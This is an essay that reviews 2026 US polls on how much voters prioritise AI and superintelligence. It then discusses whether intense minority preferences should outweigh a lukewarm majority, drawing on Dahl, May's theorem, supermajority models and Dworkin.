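Results vary widely when polls ask about importance. In an AP-NORC poll of 8 to 12 October 2026, 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote and 85% named the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The article gives these as results for 1,119 adults, but they are probably for the registered voters among them. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026), an earlier article on the same poll, reports 925 registered voters in the sample and gives slightly lower figures for all adults, including 83% for the economy.

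Respondents could clearly choose several issues, since the shares for the economy, the cost of living (84%), health care (69%), the Iran war (64%) and AI (35%) add up to 337%. The average person picked more than three of these five. The 35% for AI is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because nearly two-thirds of voters didn't choose AI even though they could choose it along with other issues.

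Other polls let respondents name only one or two issues. A monthly poll for the news outlet Puck asks voters to choose the biggest issue facing the country, and then the second biggest, from 16 options. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2% put AI first and another 2% put it second. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters an open-ended question about which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. AI was not among the answers that at least 4% gave.

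At the other extreme, Fox News (2026) reported in March that 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI. That was higher than in earlier polls but well below the share concerned about inflation, and level with the share concerned about Iran getting a nuclear bomb.

Health care is a useful yardstick for these numbers, because nobody doubts that Americans care about it.

| Poll | What people had to do | AI | Health care | Top issue |
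|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, March | Say how concerned they are (extremely or very) | 66% | 81% | Inflation, 86% |
| AP-NORC, October | Name the most important issues for their vote | 35% | 69% | Economy, 85% |
| Puck, July | Pick the two biggest issues facing the country | 4% | 13% | Cost of living, 45% |
| Pew Research Center, July | Name one issue for candidates to discuss | Under 4% | 5% | Economy, 29% |

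Health care falls from 81% to 5% as the questions get more restrictive, so a similar fall for AI does not show that concern about AI is unusually shallow. AI trails health care on every question in the table, by a modest margin when people rate their concern and a wide one when they have to choose.

The October figure from the polling company Gallup is narrower, covering only data-centre construction. EconoTimes reports that 30% of registered voters rated this extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists Iran, the economy and health care as the top three issues in Gallup's poll. It is quite striking that 30% gave a type of building this rating during a war.

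People can object to a data centre without having any view on superintelligence. Quinnipiac found 72% against building an AI data centre in their own community and 21% in favour. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor who works on the Quinnipiac poll, told EconoTimes that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address", which superintelligence doesn't yet have. Some opponents of data centres may see them as a way to slow AI down, but others would object just as much to a warehouse that used as much electricity.

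### Above abortion and near the bottom

The polling firm Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January 2026, although its importance was rising faster than that of any other issue. An April report on the firm's polling placed AI above guns, climate and abortion. AI may have climbed the list between January and April, but these rankings don't establish that it did, because guns, climate and abortion could have been among the ten issues already below it in January.

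In Puck's July poll, AI's combined 4% was higher than the 2% each for gun rights and abortion, but lower than the 6% for the environment and climate change. All of these issues were far below the cost of living.

The comparison with abortion also shows that AI's 4% doesn't prove people are indifferent to AI. Abortion gets only 2%, yet millions of people feel intensely about it. It has some of the most committed activists in American politics on both sides, and many voters would never support a candidate who disagreed with them about it.

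Calling an issue "fastest-rising" can also mislead, because an issue that starts near zero can double its share and remain near zero. Puck's combined figure for AI was 3% in its *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and 4% in May, June and July. A one-point change in rounded percentages could easily be chance, so those four months show no clear trend.

General attitudes to AI have become more negative over a longer period. Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that a growing number of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The September edition put the share at 53%, little changed from March. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Neither series measures how much priority people give AI, which may not rise even as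 their views become more negative.

The July figures also came before a series of public warnings in September from current and former researchers at AI companies, some of whom said that AI could kill everyone. People may have given AI a higher priority after that, but we can't tell from the October figure of 35%, because Puck and AP-NORC asked different questions.

Congressional staff had noticed that voters rank AI low. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% named AI or data centres, against 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staff barely differed on AI. If legislators mainly respond to what they think voters will punish them for, the low ranking affects policy whether or not it measures how much people care.

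### Expecting extinction and ranking it low

The starkest gap between concern and priority comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely and did not list AI, which Jain (2026) interprets as indifference in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

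If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without listing AI, only about 2%, or roughly 60 people in the sample, both thought it likely and listed AI. Another 4% or so listed AI but did not think extinction likely. So about 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% or 6% of everyone else. These are estimates from rounded figures, but expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to have made people barely more likely to treat it as a priority.

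Indifference is a weak explanation for why voters rank AI low among their concerns, since it would be strange not to mind extinction. Some people probably gave a quick answer to an alarming question without firmly believing it. Others may think extinction is decades away, or that no politician can prevent it. The last explanation has some support in the Future of Life Institute's survey, where a majority believed that someone would develop superhuman AI. A voter who thinks an outcome is inevitable has little reason to rank it above petrol prices, which Congress might be able to affect.

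These explanations have different implications for buy-in, but a ranking of issues doesn't distinguish between them. People who don't really believe their answer may be close to indifferent, while those who feel helpless may not be indifferent at all, and might care a great deal if a government asked for their consent and seemed likely to act on the answer.

The 6% who make AI a priority are therefore mostly not people who expect extinction. They might be worried about work, children, surveillance or data centres, and a few may want politicians to speed AI up, so treating them as the issue public for superintelligence would be a guess.

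### Who gives the strongest answers

Among the general public, people with strong feelings about AI's risk to human survival are mostly worried, whereas case (b) assumes that people who feel strongly mostly favor building superintelligence. Quinnipiac found that 38% of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Worried people outnumber unworried people by about 2.9 to 1 overall, and by about 3.5 to 1 among those who gave the strongest answers.

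The difference is much larger on trust in the leaders of AI companies. The 74% with little or no trust outnumber the 24% with some or a lot by about 3 to 1, but 45% have no trust at all and 3% have a lot, a ratio of 15 to 1. Similarly, 74% think it is very important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 4% think it is not important at all.

None of these questions is about whether to build superintelligence, and the 11% who are very unconcerned about extinction could include people who aren't passionate about anything. Still, if many ordinary Americans were enthusiastic about racing ahead, their enthusiasm would probably show in the answers to these questions.

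Party differences on safety are small. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a guaranteed off switch was 83% among Republicans and 88% among Democrats, and the gap on the Sanders and Casar proposal was nine points. Data centres divide the parties more. In a Pew survey that included 3,917 registered voters, 75% of Democratic voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). Among Republican voters, 44% disliked such officials and 14% liked them.

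Young adults may feel more strongly about AI than older adults. Quinnipiac's March poll found that Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation about AI and jobs, and Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI fell especially sharply among people under 30. But these results concern work and business, and they reveal more about the direction of young people's views than about how strongly they would object to superintelligence.

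The enthusiasts are hard to study because there are so few of them. The 8% who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly come to about 170 people. AP-NORC gives a margin of error of 6.6 points for the 405 independents in its sample, which implies about 10 points for a group of 170. In a poll of 1,000 people, the 5% who favour the status quo would be 50 people. Samples this small are too imprecise for comparing how strongly enthusiasts and the majority feel, so a pollster would need to deliberately recruit more enthusiasts.

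Even that would miss some of the most committed supporters, because the leading AI companies employ so few people that a national sample of 1,000 might not include any of them. The published figures show how few people want superintelligence soon, but they don't measure how badly those people want it, which case (b) requires.

### Whether the majority is lukewarm

The phrase "lukewarm majority" fits the evidence about voting reasonably well. Most Americans oppose superintelligence or want strict conditions on it, and hardly any put AI among their top two issues.

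AI may rank low partly because it competes with other issues. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted lowering the cost of living to be one of the next Congress's highest priorities, and about 7 in 10 wanted the same for ending the war. Wlezien's point about problems applies here, since prices and a war can push AI down the list without anyone caring less about it. With lower prices and no war, the same attitudes to AI might produce a much higher ranking.

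About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Only about half gave the same rating to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. Calling the public "lukewarm" therefore goes too far, because people distinguished between these goals and rated control well above two of the main arguments for going faster.

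Quinnipiac's poll is probably the best rough guide to how strongly people feel. It found that 38% of the public is very concerned about human survival and 35% is somewhat concerned. "Lukewarm" describes the second group better than the first, and applying one label to both would hide the people whose intensity matters most.

How much either group would sacrifice is uncertain. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, while 9% were opposed. This is a kind of trade-off, but most respondents wouldn't notice the slowdown. A tougher question would involve a personal sacrifice, such as a longer wait for a treatment that a family member needs.

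People who worry about AI may also be worried about something other than superintelligence. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own. Self-driving trucks don't need superintelligence, so he could lose his job even if superintelligence were permanently banned. A pollster who counted his worry as opposition to superintelligence would be attributing to him an opinion he didn't give.

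Among fears of serious harm from AI, people misusing it is a more common concern than superintelligence escaping control. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fear of misuse could still be a reason to oppose superintelligence, which would be very dangerous in a dictator's hands. But someone with that fear might accept superintelligence if a government they trusted controlled it, while someone who fears autonomous AI might not accept it under anyone's control.

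General questions about AI could instead understate opposition to superintelligence. Someone who likes their chatbot and tells a Fox News pollster that they are not very concerned about AI may never have thought about superintelligence, and may be appalled when an interviewer describes it. To show which error is larger, a poll would have to define superintelligence and ask the same people whether they support it, how strongly they feel, and how important the issue is to them.

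These polls also surveyed only Americans, who make up less than a twentieth of the public if "public buy-in" means buy-in from everyone superintelligence would affect. The United States has most of the leading AI companies and would probably receive more of the profits than most other countries.

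## Should strong preferences count for more than weak ones?

Even a perfect measure of intensity would not settle whether intensity should affect the decision. Suppose a pollster could prove that the 40 opponents in the hundred-citizen example care twice as much as the 60 supporters. Some people would conclude that the opponents should win, while others would say that the majority should win however strongly the minority feels.

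### Dahl's problem and Mr Smith's evening

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the classic statement of this problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). He compared divisions in public opinion by how many people are on each side and how strongly they feel. If nobody feels strongly, majority rule does little harm. If two sides of similar size both feel strongly, no rule is likely to keep the peace. Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, gives the American Civil War as an example. Dahl used the term "severe asymmetrical disagreement" for the case in between, where a majority slightly prefers one option and a minority strongly prefers the other. Cases (a) and (b) are both disagreements of this kind, but the minority in (b) is much smaller.

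Dahl thought that a person could accept majority rule when both sides feel about equally strongly but find it intolerable when the minority feels much more strongly than the majority. He wrote that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation". Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, quote this passage and complain that Dahl appeals only to stability and gives no ethical reason for abandoning majority rule in such cases.

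Kendall and Carey's article starts with two couples deciding how to spend the evening after dinner. They could play bridge, go to the movies, listen to chamber music or sit and chat. Mr and Mrs Jones and Mrs Smith each have only a weak preference. Mr Smith is exhausted, has listened to chamber music all afternoon, and badly wants to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey ask which choice is correct and which is most likely to keep the four on good terms. They write that some theorists think Mr Smith's choice is the answer to both questions, even if the other three all prefer the same alternative.

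Most people would probably let Mr Smith have his way. The example is easy because his friends can see that he is tired, lose almost nothing by giving in, and can play bridge next week. When a country decides on superintelligence, millions of strangers can't see how the others feel, and the losers may not get another chance to decide.

The two questions can also have different answers. Kendall and Carey care about intensity largely because people who feel strongly may stop cooperating if they lose, and a political system works better when each side can foresee how the other will react. They reject the idea that intense preferences should prevail "just because they are intense". Stability matters, but prioritizing it rewards whoever is most willing to cause trouble. If opponents of superintelligence would block roads and supporters would only write letters, a government that wanted to avoid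 disruption would side with the opponents, even if both groups cared equally.

According to Wikisum, Dahl considered judicial review and the equal representation of states in the US Senate, and concluded that no "solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules". The Senate doesn't help much because extra senators for small states give more power to everyone who lives there, including people who don't care about the issue.

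### The case for weighting

The argument for giving strong preferences more weight is utilitarian, meaning that it judges a decision by its total effect on people's welfare. It has three premises:

1. A collective decision should produce as much welfare as possible for the people it affects.
2. The intensity of a person's preference shows how much welfare that person would gain or lose.
3. Different people's intensities can be compared on one scale and added.

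If all three are true, a government should add up the intensities on each side and choose the side with the larger total.

Let *v* be +1 for a person who favours building superintelligence and −1 for a person who opposes it, and let *d* be the difference that the outcome makes to that person's welfare. Building raises total welfare if the sum of *d* × *v* over everyone is positive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the Rae-Taylor theorem, which shows that majority rule does best for everyone's expected welfare if each person is equally likely to favour either option and *d* is the same for everybody. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey later showed that when *d* varies, total welfare is highest if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to *d*.

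On utilitarian grounds, a headcount is the special case of a weighted count that is right when everybody has the same amount at stake. The break-even ratio, the majority's share divided by the minority's, is how many times more than the majority the minority must have at stake, on average, before the two methods disagree. It is 1.5 for a 60 to 40 split and 12.8 for the 64% and 5% in the Future of Life Institute's poll.

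Each premise can be challenged. Someone can reject the first because it ignores who bears the losses. If the 40 opponents each lose 1.4 and the 60 supporters each gain 1, the total gain from building is 60 and the total loss is 56, so the premise favors building even though each opponent loses more than any supporter gains. A person who gives extra weight to large individual losses would decide against building.

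The argument relies on the second premise more than it first appears. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's result concerns stakes, or what people stand to gain or lose, while a survey measures how strongly they feel. The call-centre worker who has never thought about superintelligence has a high stake in it but a preference intensity of zero. Strong feeling can also come from moral conviction or a mistaken belief about risk, and it isn't obvious that either should count as welfare. A supporter of weighting could propose giving people power in proportion to their stakes instead, but then somebody would have to decide how much each person has at stake.

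### The case for counting everyone equally

The main alternative starts from political equality. Dahl wrote in a later book, discussed in Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl*, that "Majority rule is justified only as a means of achieving political equality". On this view, a vote is a share of power over common decisions, and each citizen is entitled to the same share.

Equality can support either answer, though. Hyland argues in *Majority rule* that people have equal worth, so their interests deserve equal weight, and so the majority's option should win because it satisfies more people. A utilitarian can accept the first two steps and reject the third, because giving equal weight to everyone's interests means that a large interest counts for more than a small one, whoever has it. For example, a doctor who treats all patients as equals will put saving one patient's leg ahead of saving another's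 hat.

The mathematician Kenneth May (1952) gave a more exact argument in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. He proved that for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. Hansen's (2009) lecture slides on the theorem, *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, give, for each condition, a rule that breaks it but meets the other three.

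| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives one definite result, which may be a tie, for every possible set of votes | In a tie, adopt both options |
| Anonymity | Only the number of votes matters, and not who cast them | Count one particular person's vote twice |
| Neutrality | If every voter switched sides, the result would switch too | Require two-thirds for one of the options |
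| Positive responsiveness | If there is a tie and one voter moves towards an option, that option wins | Require unanimity for either option, and otherwise declare a tie |

The proof starts with an even split. Suppose 50 citizens vote for building superintelligence, 50 vote against, and the rule picks building. If all 100 switch sides, neutrality requires the rule to pick not building. But the count is still 50 to 50, and under anonymity only the count matters, so the result must stay the same. Both conditions can hold only if the rule declares a tie. If one opponent then becomes a supporter, positive responsiveness breaks the tie in favour of building, and further converts can't undo that. So building wins whenever it has more votes, and by the same reasoning it loses whenever it has fewer.

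In May's theorem, voters can express only which option they prefer, or that they are indifferent. This excludes intensity before any of the theorem's conditions apply, so the result doesn't prove that intensity shouldn't count.

Suppose instead that each ballot carries a number, such as +1 for mild support and −3 for strong opposition, and the rule adds up the numbers. This rule gives a result for every set of ballots, it doesn't matter who cast which ballot, and reversing every number's sign reverses the result. If the total is tied and one person's number goes up, the proposal wins. So the rule satisfies natural versions of all four conditions. A headcount fails the last one on these ballots, because a tie remains a tie when somebody's mild support becomes strong.

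May's theorem doesn't support adding up voters' intensity scores either, since adding the cubes of those scores would meet the same conditions and give people with strong preferences far more power. The theorem shows that majority rule has no good alternative if we record only which option each voter prefers, and treat all voters equally and all options equally. The decision to leave out intensity needs a separate defence.

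The best defence, I think many democrats would say, is about who gets to judge.

A weighted count has to give some official the power to accept or reject each citizen's account of how much they care, or to design the scale on which they report it. A headcount avoids this, and it also gives people with calm temperaments the same influence as people who feel strongly about everything.

Equal treatment doesn't require May's anonymity condition. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues point out in *Equitable Voting Rules* (2021) that many procedures violate it while giving voters identical roles. Suppose nine voters are divided into three districts of three, and an option needs a majority in two districts to win. Four votes are enough if they are split 2, 2 and 0 across the districts, but not if they are split 2, 1 and 1. The result depends on who cast the votes, yet no voter has a privileged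 position. Departing from a national headcount is therefore not automatically unfair, although this doesn't show that weighting by intensity is fair.

### Treating the two options alike

The neutrality condition fits superintelligence worst. A country that keeps a prohibition for another year can still lift it later, but if somebody builds superintelligence, the country may not be able to reverse that, because the system might be impossible to switch off or the economy might quickly come to depend on it.

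Some familiar rules break neutrality for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the presumption of innocence, which makes convicting harder than acquitting. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, accept such rules but insist that favouring a default needs its own justification, since otherwise the default can win with hardly any support. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* agrees that a justification is necessary and defends a three-fifths rule for government spending on the grounds that it can offset the influence of special interests. A similar argument could apply in case (b), where well-funded companies want to build.

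Irreversibility provides another justification. Suppose building superintelligence this year would make 55 of 100 citizens better off by 1 each for the year, and the other 45 worse off by 1 each. By next year, everyone will know more. In that second year, either 70 would gain and 30 lose, or 30 would gain and 70 lose. Both outcomes are equally likely, and nobody yet knows which group they would be in.

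If the country builds now, total welfare rises by 10 this year and by an expected 0 next year. If it waits, it gains nothing this year, but there is an even chance that 70 people would gain from building next year. It would build only in that case, and total welfare would rise by 40. Waiting is therefore worth an expected 20, twice as much as building now. A simple majority would still build now, because each of the 55 current winners expects to gain 1 from doing so and only 0.2 from waiting. In this example, building now is better only if more than 60 citizens would gain from it this year.

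In *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) model a large electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to adopt an option it can't undo. In their model, simple majorities adopt the option too easily, and setting the threshold too low can be much worse than setting it too high. They also consider a rule that requires another vote unless one side wins by a clear margin, which settles the matter for good.

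*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) calculates the best voting threshold in a two-period model where voters learn over time whether a project would benefit them, and each has an even chance of benefiting. If all ratios of winners' gains to losers' losses are equally likely in a certain sense, the best single rule requires between about 63.6% and 66.7% of the vote. The paper uses one threshold for every project because people would dispute the size of the gains and losses. Any attempt to weigh intensity directly has the same problem.

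These percentages depend on the models' assumptions, and neither model includes a risk of extinction. But both give a reason to require more than 50% support for building superintelligence, even if every citizen cares equally. Qvortrup and Trueblood go further and argue that without a supermajority requirement, binding referendums on constitutional issues can't provide the equality that majority rule is supposed to ensure.

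A two-thirds rule has the same effect as giving each vote against building superintelligence double weight. In the hundred-citizen example, it produces the same result as the weighted count without measuring intensity. It's a crude substitute, because it gives opponents the extra weight even if they don't care much.

The extra hurdle also has to apply to building superintelligence, even if the law currently permits it. The United States had no prohibition on superintelligence in late 2026, so a rule that protected the legal status quo would have made it harder to stop companies from building it. Requiring two-thirds support for either option wouldn't avoid the problem, because companies will either build it or not while the public is undecided.

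A serious objection to all this is that waiting also does irreversible harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence might prevent many such deaths. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 with superintelligence and rejuvenation medicine, then building it now would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

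This calculation counts only people who are already alive, and it compares building now with never building. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, a delay is often worthwhile, though usually for only a few years unless the initial risk is very high. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. A real scientific consensus on safety would change those circumstances, and the Statement requires one before the prohibition ends. By then the risk of catastrophe should be much lower, so deaths from delay would matter more relative to it.

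In Messner and Polborn's model, the option to wait can leave society worse off, even under the best voting rule, because voters may postpone a good project and then make a bad decision later. Neutrality is probably still wrong for superintelligence, but these drawbacks are a reason to prefer a moderate supermajority to near-unanimity.

### Testing both ways of counting

The economist Kenneth Arrow rejected the third premise of the case for weighting, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". If he was right, the claim that one person cares twice as much as another is neither true nor false. In practice, people make such comparisons constantly, as Mr Smith's friends did. The economist Amartya Sen argued that comparisons of welfare can be legitimate when a planner is judging which outcome is better, even if they don't belong in a voting method.

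A reasonable compromise is that people can recognise large differences in intensity but not small ones. This makes weighting unreliable in case (a), where the break-even ratio is 1.5. The outcome depends on whether opponents care 1.4 or 1.6 times as much as supporters, and nobody can reliably tell which.

A more practical difficulty is that people can exaggerate. Suppose citizens rate their concern from 1 to 10, and 60 supporters would honestly answer 5 while 40 opponents would honestly answer 8. If everyone is honest, the opponents win by 320 to 300. If the supporters all claim to be at 10 and the opponents stay honest, the supporters win by 600 to 320. If everyone claims to be at 10, the result is 600 to 400, the same ratio as a simple headcount. Weighting is therefore pointless if everyone exaggerates, and it puts honest people at a disadvantage if only some do.

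Friends who meet every week have some protection against exaggeration, because Mr Smith can't plausibly claim to be exhausted every time. Strangers need some other reason to be honest, such as having to give something up to express a strong preference. A headcount between two options doesn't have this problem, since nobody can gain by voting against the side they prefer.

Weighting also seems to let a single fanatic decide the outcome. If 60 citizens favour building with an intensity of 1 and 39 oppose it with an intensity of 1, the last opponent needs an intensity of only 22 to tip the result. One answer is to cap the weights. If nobody can count for more than three times as much as anyone else, a minority of less than a quarter can never outvote the rest. The cap is arbitrary, but so are most voting thresholds, and it removes the worst cases. A utilitarian could also reply that the outcome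 affects the fanatic's welfare less than the fanatic's rhetoric suggests.

If all preferences count equally, then in the extreme case 51 people with a trivial preference can impose a disaster on 49. The political theorist Henry Mayo accepted even this. Kendall and Carey quote his answer to whether a lukewarm bare majority should overrule passionate dissenters: "In such artificial terms the answer is yes". Mayo thought this would hardly ever happen, except to permanent or alienated minorities. With superintelligence, it could happen to people in neither kind of minority, because the issue is new and cuts across party lines.

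Another problem with weighting is that people may seem not to care because they haven't had the time or information to form a view. A nurse working double shifts may never have read about superintelligence, while an employee of an AI company is paid to think about it all day. A weighted count would give the employee more influence, even though the nurse may have as much to lose.

Dahl's early work faced a related criticism. Krouse (1982) explains in *Polyarchy & Participation* that Dahl described American democracy as "minorities rule", in which organised minorities bargain with each other while most people remain apathetic. Critics saw this as a defence of rule by elites. Dahl replied, in part, that most people prefer to spend their time on private life. This is a fair point about people who have considered an issue and decided to leave it to others, but it doesn't cover people who never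 had the chance to consider it.

Researchers could address this by informing people, and perhaps paying them for their time, before measuring how much they care. A headcount also needs informed voters, since otherwise it adds up guesses. But ignorance is a bigger problem when preferences are weighted by intensity, because an uninformed person may choose the wrong side and also count for less by caring less than they would if informed.

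The hardest objection to equal counting is that the same minority can always lose. Suppose the same 40% of citizens are outvoted on every issue for decades, including the few they care about most. Their votes count equally every time but never change the outcome.

Defenders of majority rule reply that the people in the minority usually change from one issue to the next. Those who lose on superintelligence might win on health care, and groups can trade support, each giving way on what it cares about less. This works well for ordinary policy but poorly for a decision that might permanently change who holds power, because the losers may have no later vote in which to recover. Giving strong preferences more weight would help a permanent minority on issues where it cares much more than the majority, but it would do nothing for a minority that cares no more than the majority about any issue.

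### Adding preferences and getting consent

So far, both methods add up preferences to decide what a group should do. Getting people's consent is a different thing. If two dying patients each need one of my kidneys

A surgeon may not take a person's organs without consent just because the patients who need them want them more, however strong the patients' combined preferences are.

"Public buy-in" could mean that the public on balance prefers building superintelligence, in which case how strongly people hold their preferences may be relevant. It could also mean that the public has given permission, which depends on whether people understood what they were agreeing to and could have refused.

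On this second reading, mild approval counts as full consent. A patient who shrugs and says "fine, go ahead" has authorised an operation just as much as one who begs for it. People can even consent to something while strongly preferring an alternative. Kendall and Carey describe a man who longs to abandon his family but goes home out of duty, and they object to calling going home his preference. Similarly, a citizen might intensely dislike superintelligence and still agree to it because a fair vote favoured it.

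A mild answer can be a sign that the respondent doesn't understand the question, though. Someone who first heard of superintelligence a minute ago and somewhat supports it may not know what they are approving, so their answer is poor evidence of consent. The remedy is to explain the proposal and ask again. If the answer is still a mild yes, there is no good reason to count it as less than full permission. It may still fall short of "strong" buy-in, which could also require enthusiasm.

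If building superintelligence required everyone's consent, a single refusal would stop it, however mild. But no large country could govern itself this way. Goodin and List describe supermajorities as a second-best solution for people who would ideally want unanimity but recognise that it is impractical. Even if 90% agree, the other 10% haven't consented. At most, they have accepted a procedure that sometimes goes against them.

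People who accept a procedure don't usually accept every result it might produce. Most people would accept being outvoted on tax rates, but few would let a majority vote to take their kidneys. An opponent who expects superintelligence to kill everyone sees the decision to build it as more like the vote on kidneys. A supporter can reply that governments already expose people to some risk without asking each of them, for example by licensing power stations and airports.

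Strong refusal by some people therefore doesn't automatically defeat consent by the public as a whole, but it is a reason to check whether the majority is deciding something it has no right to decide alone. If it is, the solution might be to give major groups a veto or to require separate assent from the people most affected. Giving strong objections more weight in the national count wouldn't solve that problem.

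### What follows in the two cases

The table applies each rule to the 60 to 40 example and to the Future of Life Institute's 64% and 5%, leaving out respondents in neither group.

| Rule | Case (a): 60 mildly for building, 40 strongly against | Case (b): 64 against building, 5 strongly for |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Build | Keep the prohibition |
| Two-thirds needed to build | Keep the prohibition | Keep the prohibition |
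| Weighted count | Keep the prohibition if opponents care more than 1.5 times as much | Build if supporters care more than 12.8 times as much |
| Consent from everyone | Keep the prohibition | Keep the prohibition |

In case (a), the choice of rule decides the outcome. A 60% majority is enough for people who want every preference counted equally and neither option favored, but not for those who think an irreversible step needs a higher threshold. The second group doesn't have to prove that opponents care more, which makes the argument from irreversibility more useful in practice than the argument from intensity, because a ratio of 1.5 in intensity is too small to measure reliably. Strong opposition would still be a reason to find out what the 40 object to and whether changing the plan would satisfy them.

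In case (b), only a weighted count could favour building, and 12.8 is probably an underestimate of what it would take. The ratio compares averages, and the majority's average may not be low. If half of the 64 opponents care five times as much as the other half, their total is 192 (32 × 1 + 32 × 5). Each of the 5 supporters would then have to care more than 38 times as much as a lukewarm opponent. Some might, but it's hard to believe that they would all care so much more than people who fear for their children's lives.

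Someone who thinks intense opposition should block building in case (a), but intense support shouldn't permit it in case (b), may look inconsistent. They could reply that strong opposition can justify waiting because a country that waits can still build later, but it may be unable to undo the decision once it has built superintelligence. This defence is weakest against a supporter who is dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure, because that person can't wait for a later decision.

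## Does strong feeling reflect interests, moral convictions or beliefs about risk?

Three people might tell a pollster that they strongly oppose building superintelligence, each for a different reason. A translator expects it to end a career that took 20 years to build. A monk thinks it is wrong to hand over human judgment to a machine, even if doing so made everyone richer. An engineer has no objection in principle but puts the chance that it kills everyone at 20%.

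If all three feel equally strongly, a weighted count treats them alike, but different things would change their minds. The translator might accept superintelligence in return for a guaranteed income, the engineer would want evidence that it was safe, and probably nothing would persuade the monk. Supporters also feel strongly because of personal interest, moral or religious conviction, or beliefs about risk. A patient may want a cure, a philosopher may think humanity has a duty to create greater minds than its own, and an investor may think the danger is negligible.

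The welfare argument for weighting fits the translator and the patient best, since their feelings reflect what they personally stand to gain or lose.

### Convictions

The political theorist Peter Jones addressed cases like the monk's in a 1988 article, *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making*. Jones separates wanting something from believing that it is right. If the purpose of a vote is to satisfy people's wants, it makes sense to ask how much they want each outcome. But a belief about what is right can be mistaken, and holding it more strongly doesn't make it any less mistaken.

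This seems to describe the monk's request correctly. If a government kept the prohibition because lifting it would upset the monk, the monk could fairly complain that the government had misunderstood the objection. The monk claims that building superintelligence is wrong, and that it would be equally wrong if the monk were calmer.

A supporter of weighting can reply that people suffer when others override their convictions, and that this suffering is a loss of welfare like any other. The monk's distress would then count whether or not the monk is right.

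The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this move. He distinguished a personal preference, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from an external preference, about what other people should have. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, quotes Dworkin's example of a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant may favour the policy because it improves the applicant's own chances, or out of contempt for black people. Dworkin thought that a sum of preferences should leave out preferences based on contempt, because otherwise people's chances of getting what they want depend on how much others respect them.

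*Is There a Right to Pornography?* (Dworkin, 1981) argues against counting people's preferences about how much others should count, whether those preferences come from affection or contempt. Suppose many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count double. If a government that claims to weigh everyone equally also counts these wishes, Sarah gets more than her share, much as if the constitution had given her extra weight. The same applies to a Nazi who wants Jews to have less. Adding up preferences is attractive because it treats people as equals, so it can't also try to satisfy a demand that some people count for less.

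Dworkin had called counting external preferences a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving them out undercounts the people who hold them. Chang thinks that including them looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. Chang also doubts that utilitarians strictly contradict themselves by including them, since a utilitarian can think a political theory false, argue against it, and still count its believers' disappointment. But Chang concedes that such a utilitarian would partly be polling opinion, and would sacrifice some people's interests to a false theory because it was popular.

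The philosopher R. M. Hare defended counting every desire by arguing that no actual Nazis had desires intense enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang points out that this doesn't help much, because the weaker desires of enough Nazis could together outweigh that suffering.

Dworkin's objection is harder to apply to superintelligence than to pornography, because reading pornography at home has little effect on the neighbours, whereas superintelligence could change everyone's life. The monk may want other people to stop relying on machines, which is an external preference, but may also want to live in a society that humans run, which is at least partly a personal one. Dworkin admitted that motives are often mixed like this and that we lack the vocabulary to separate them.

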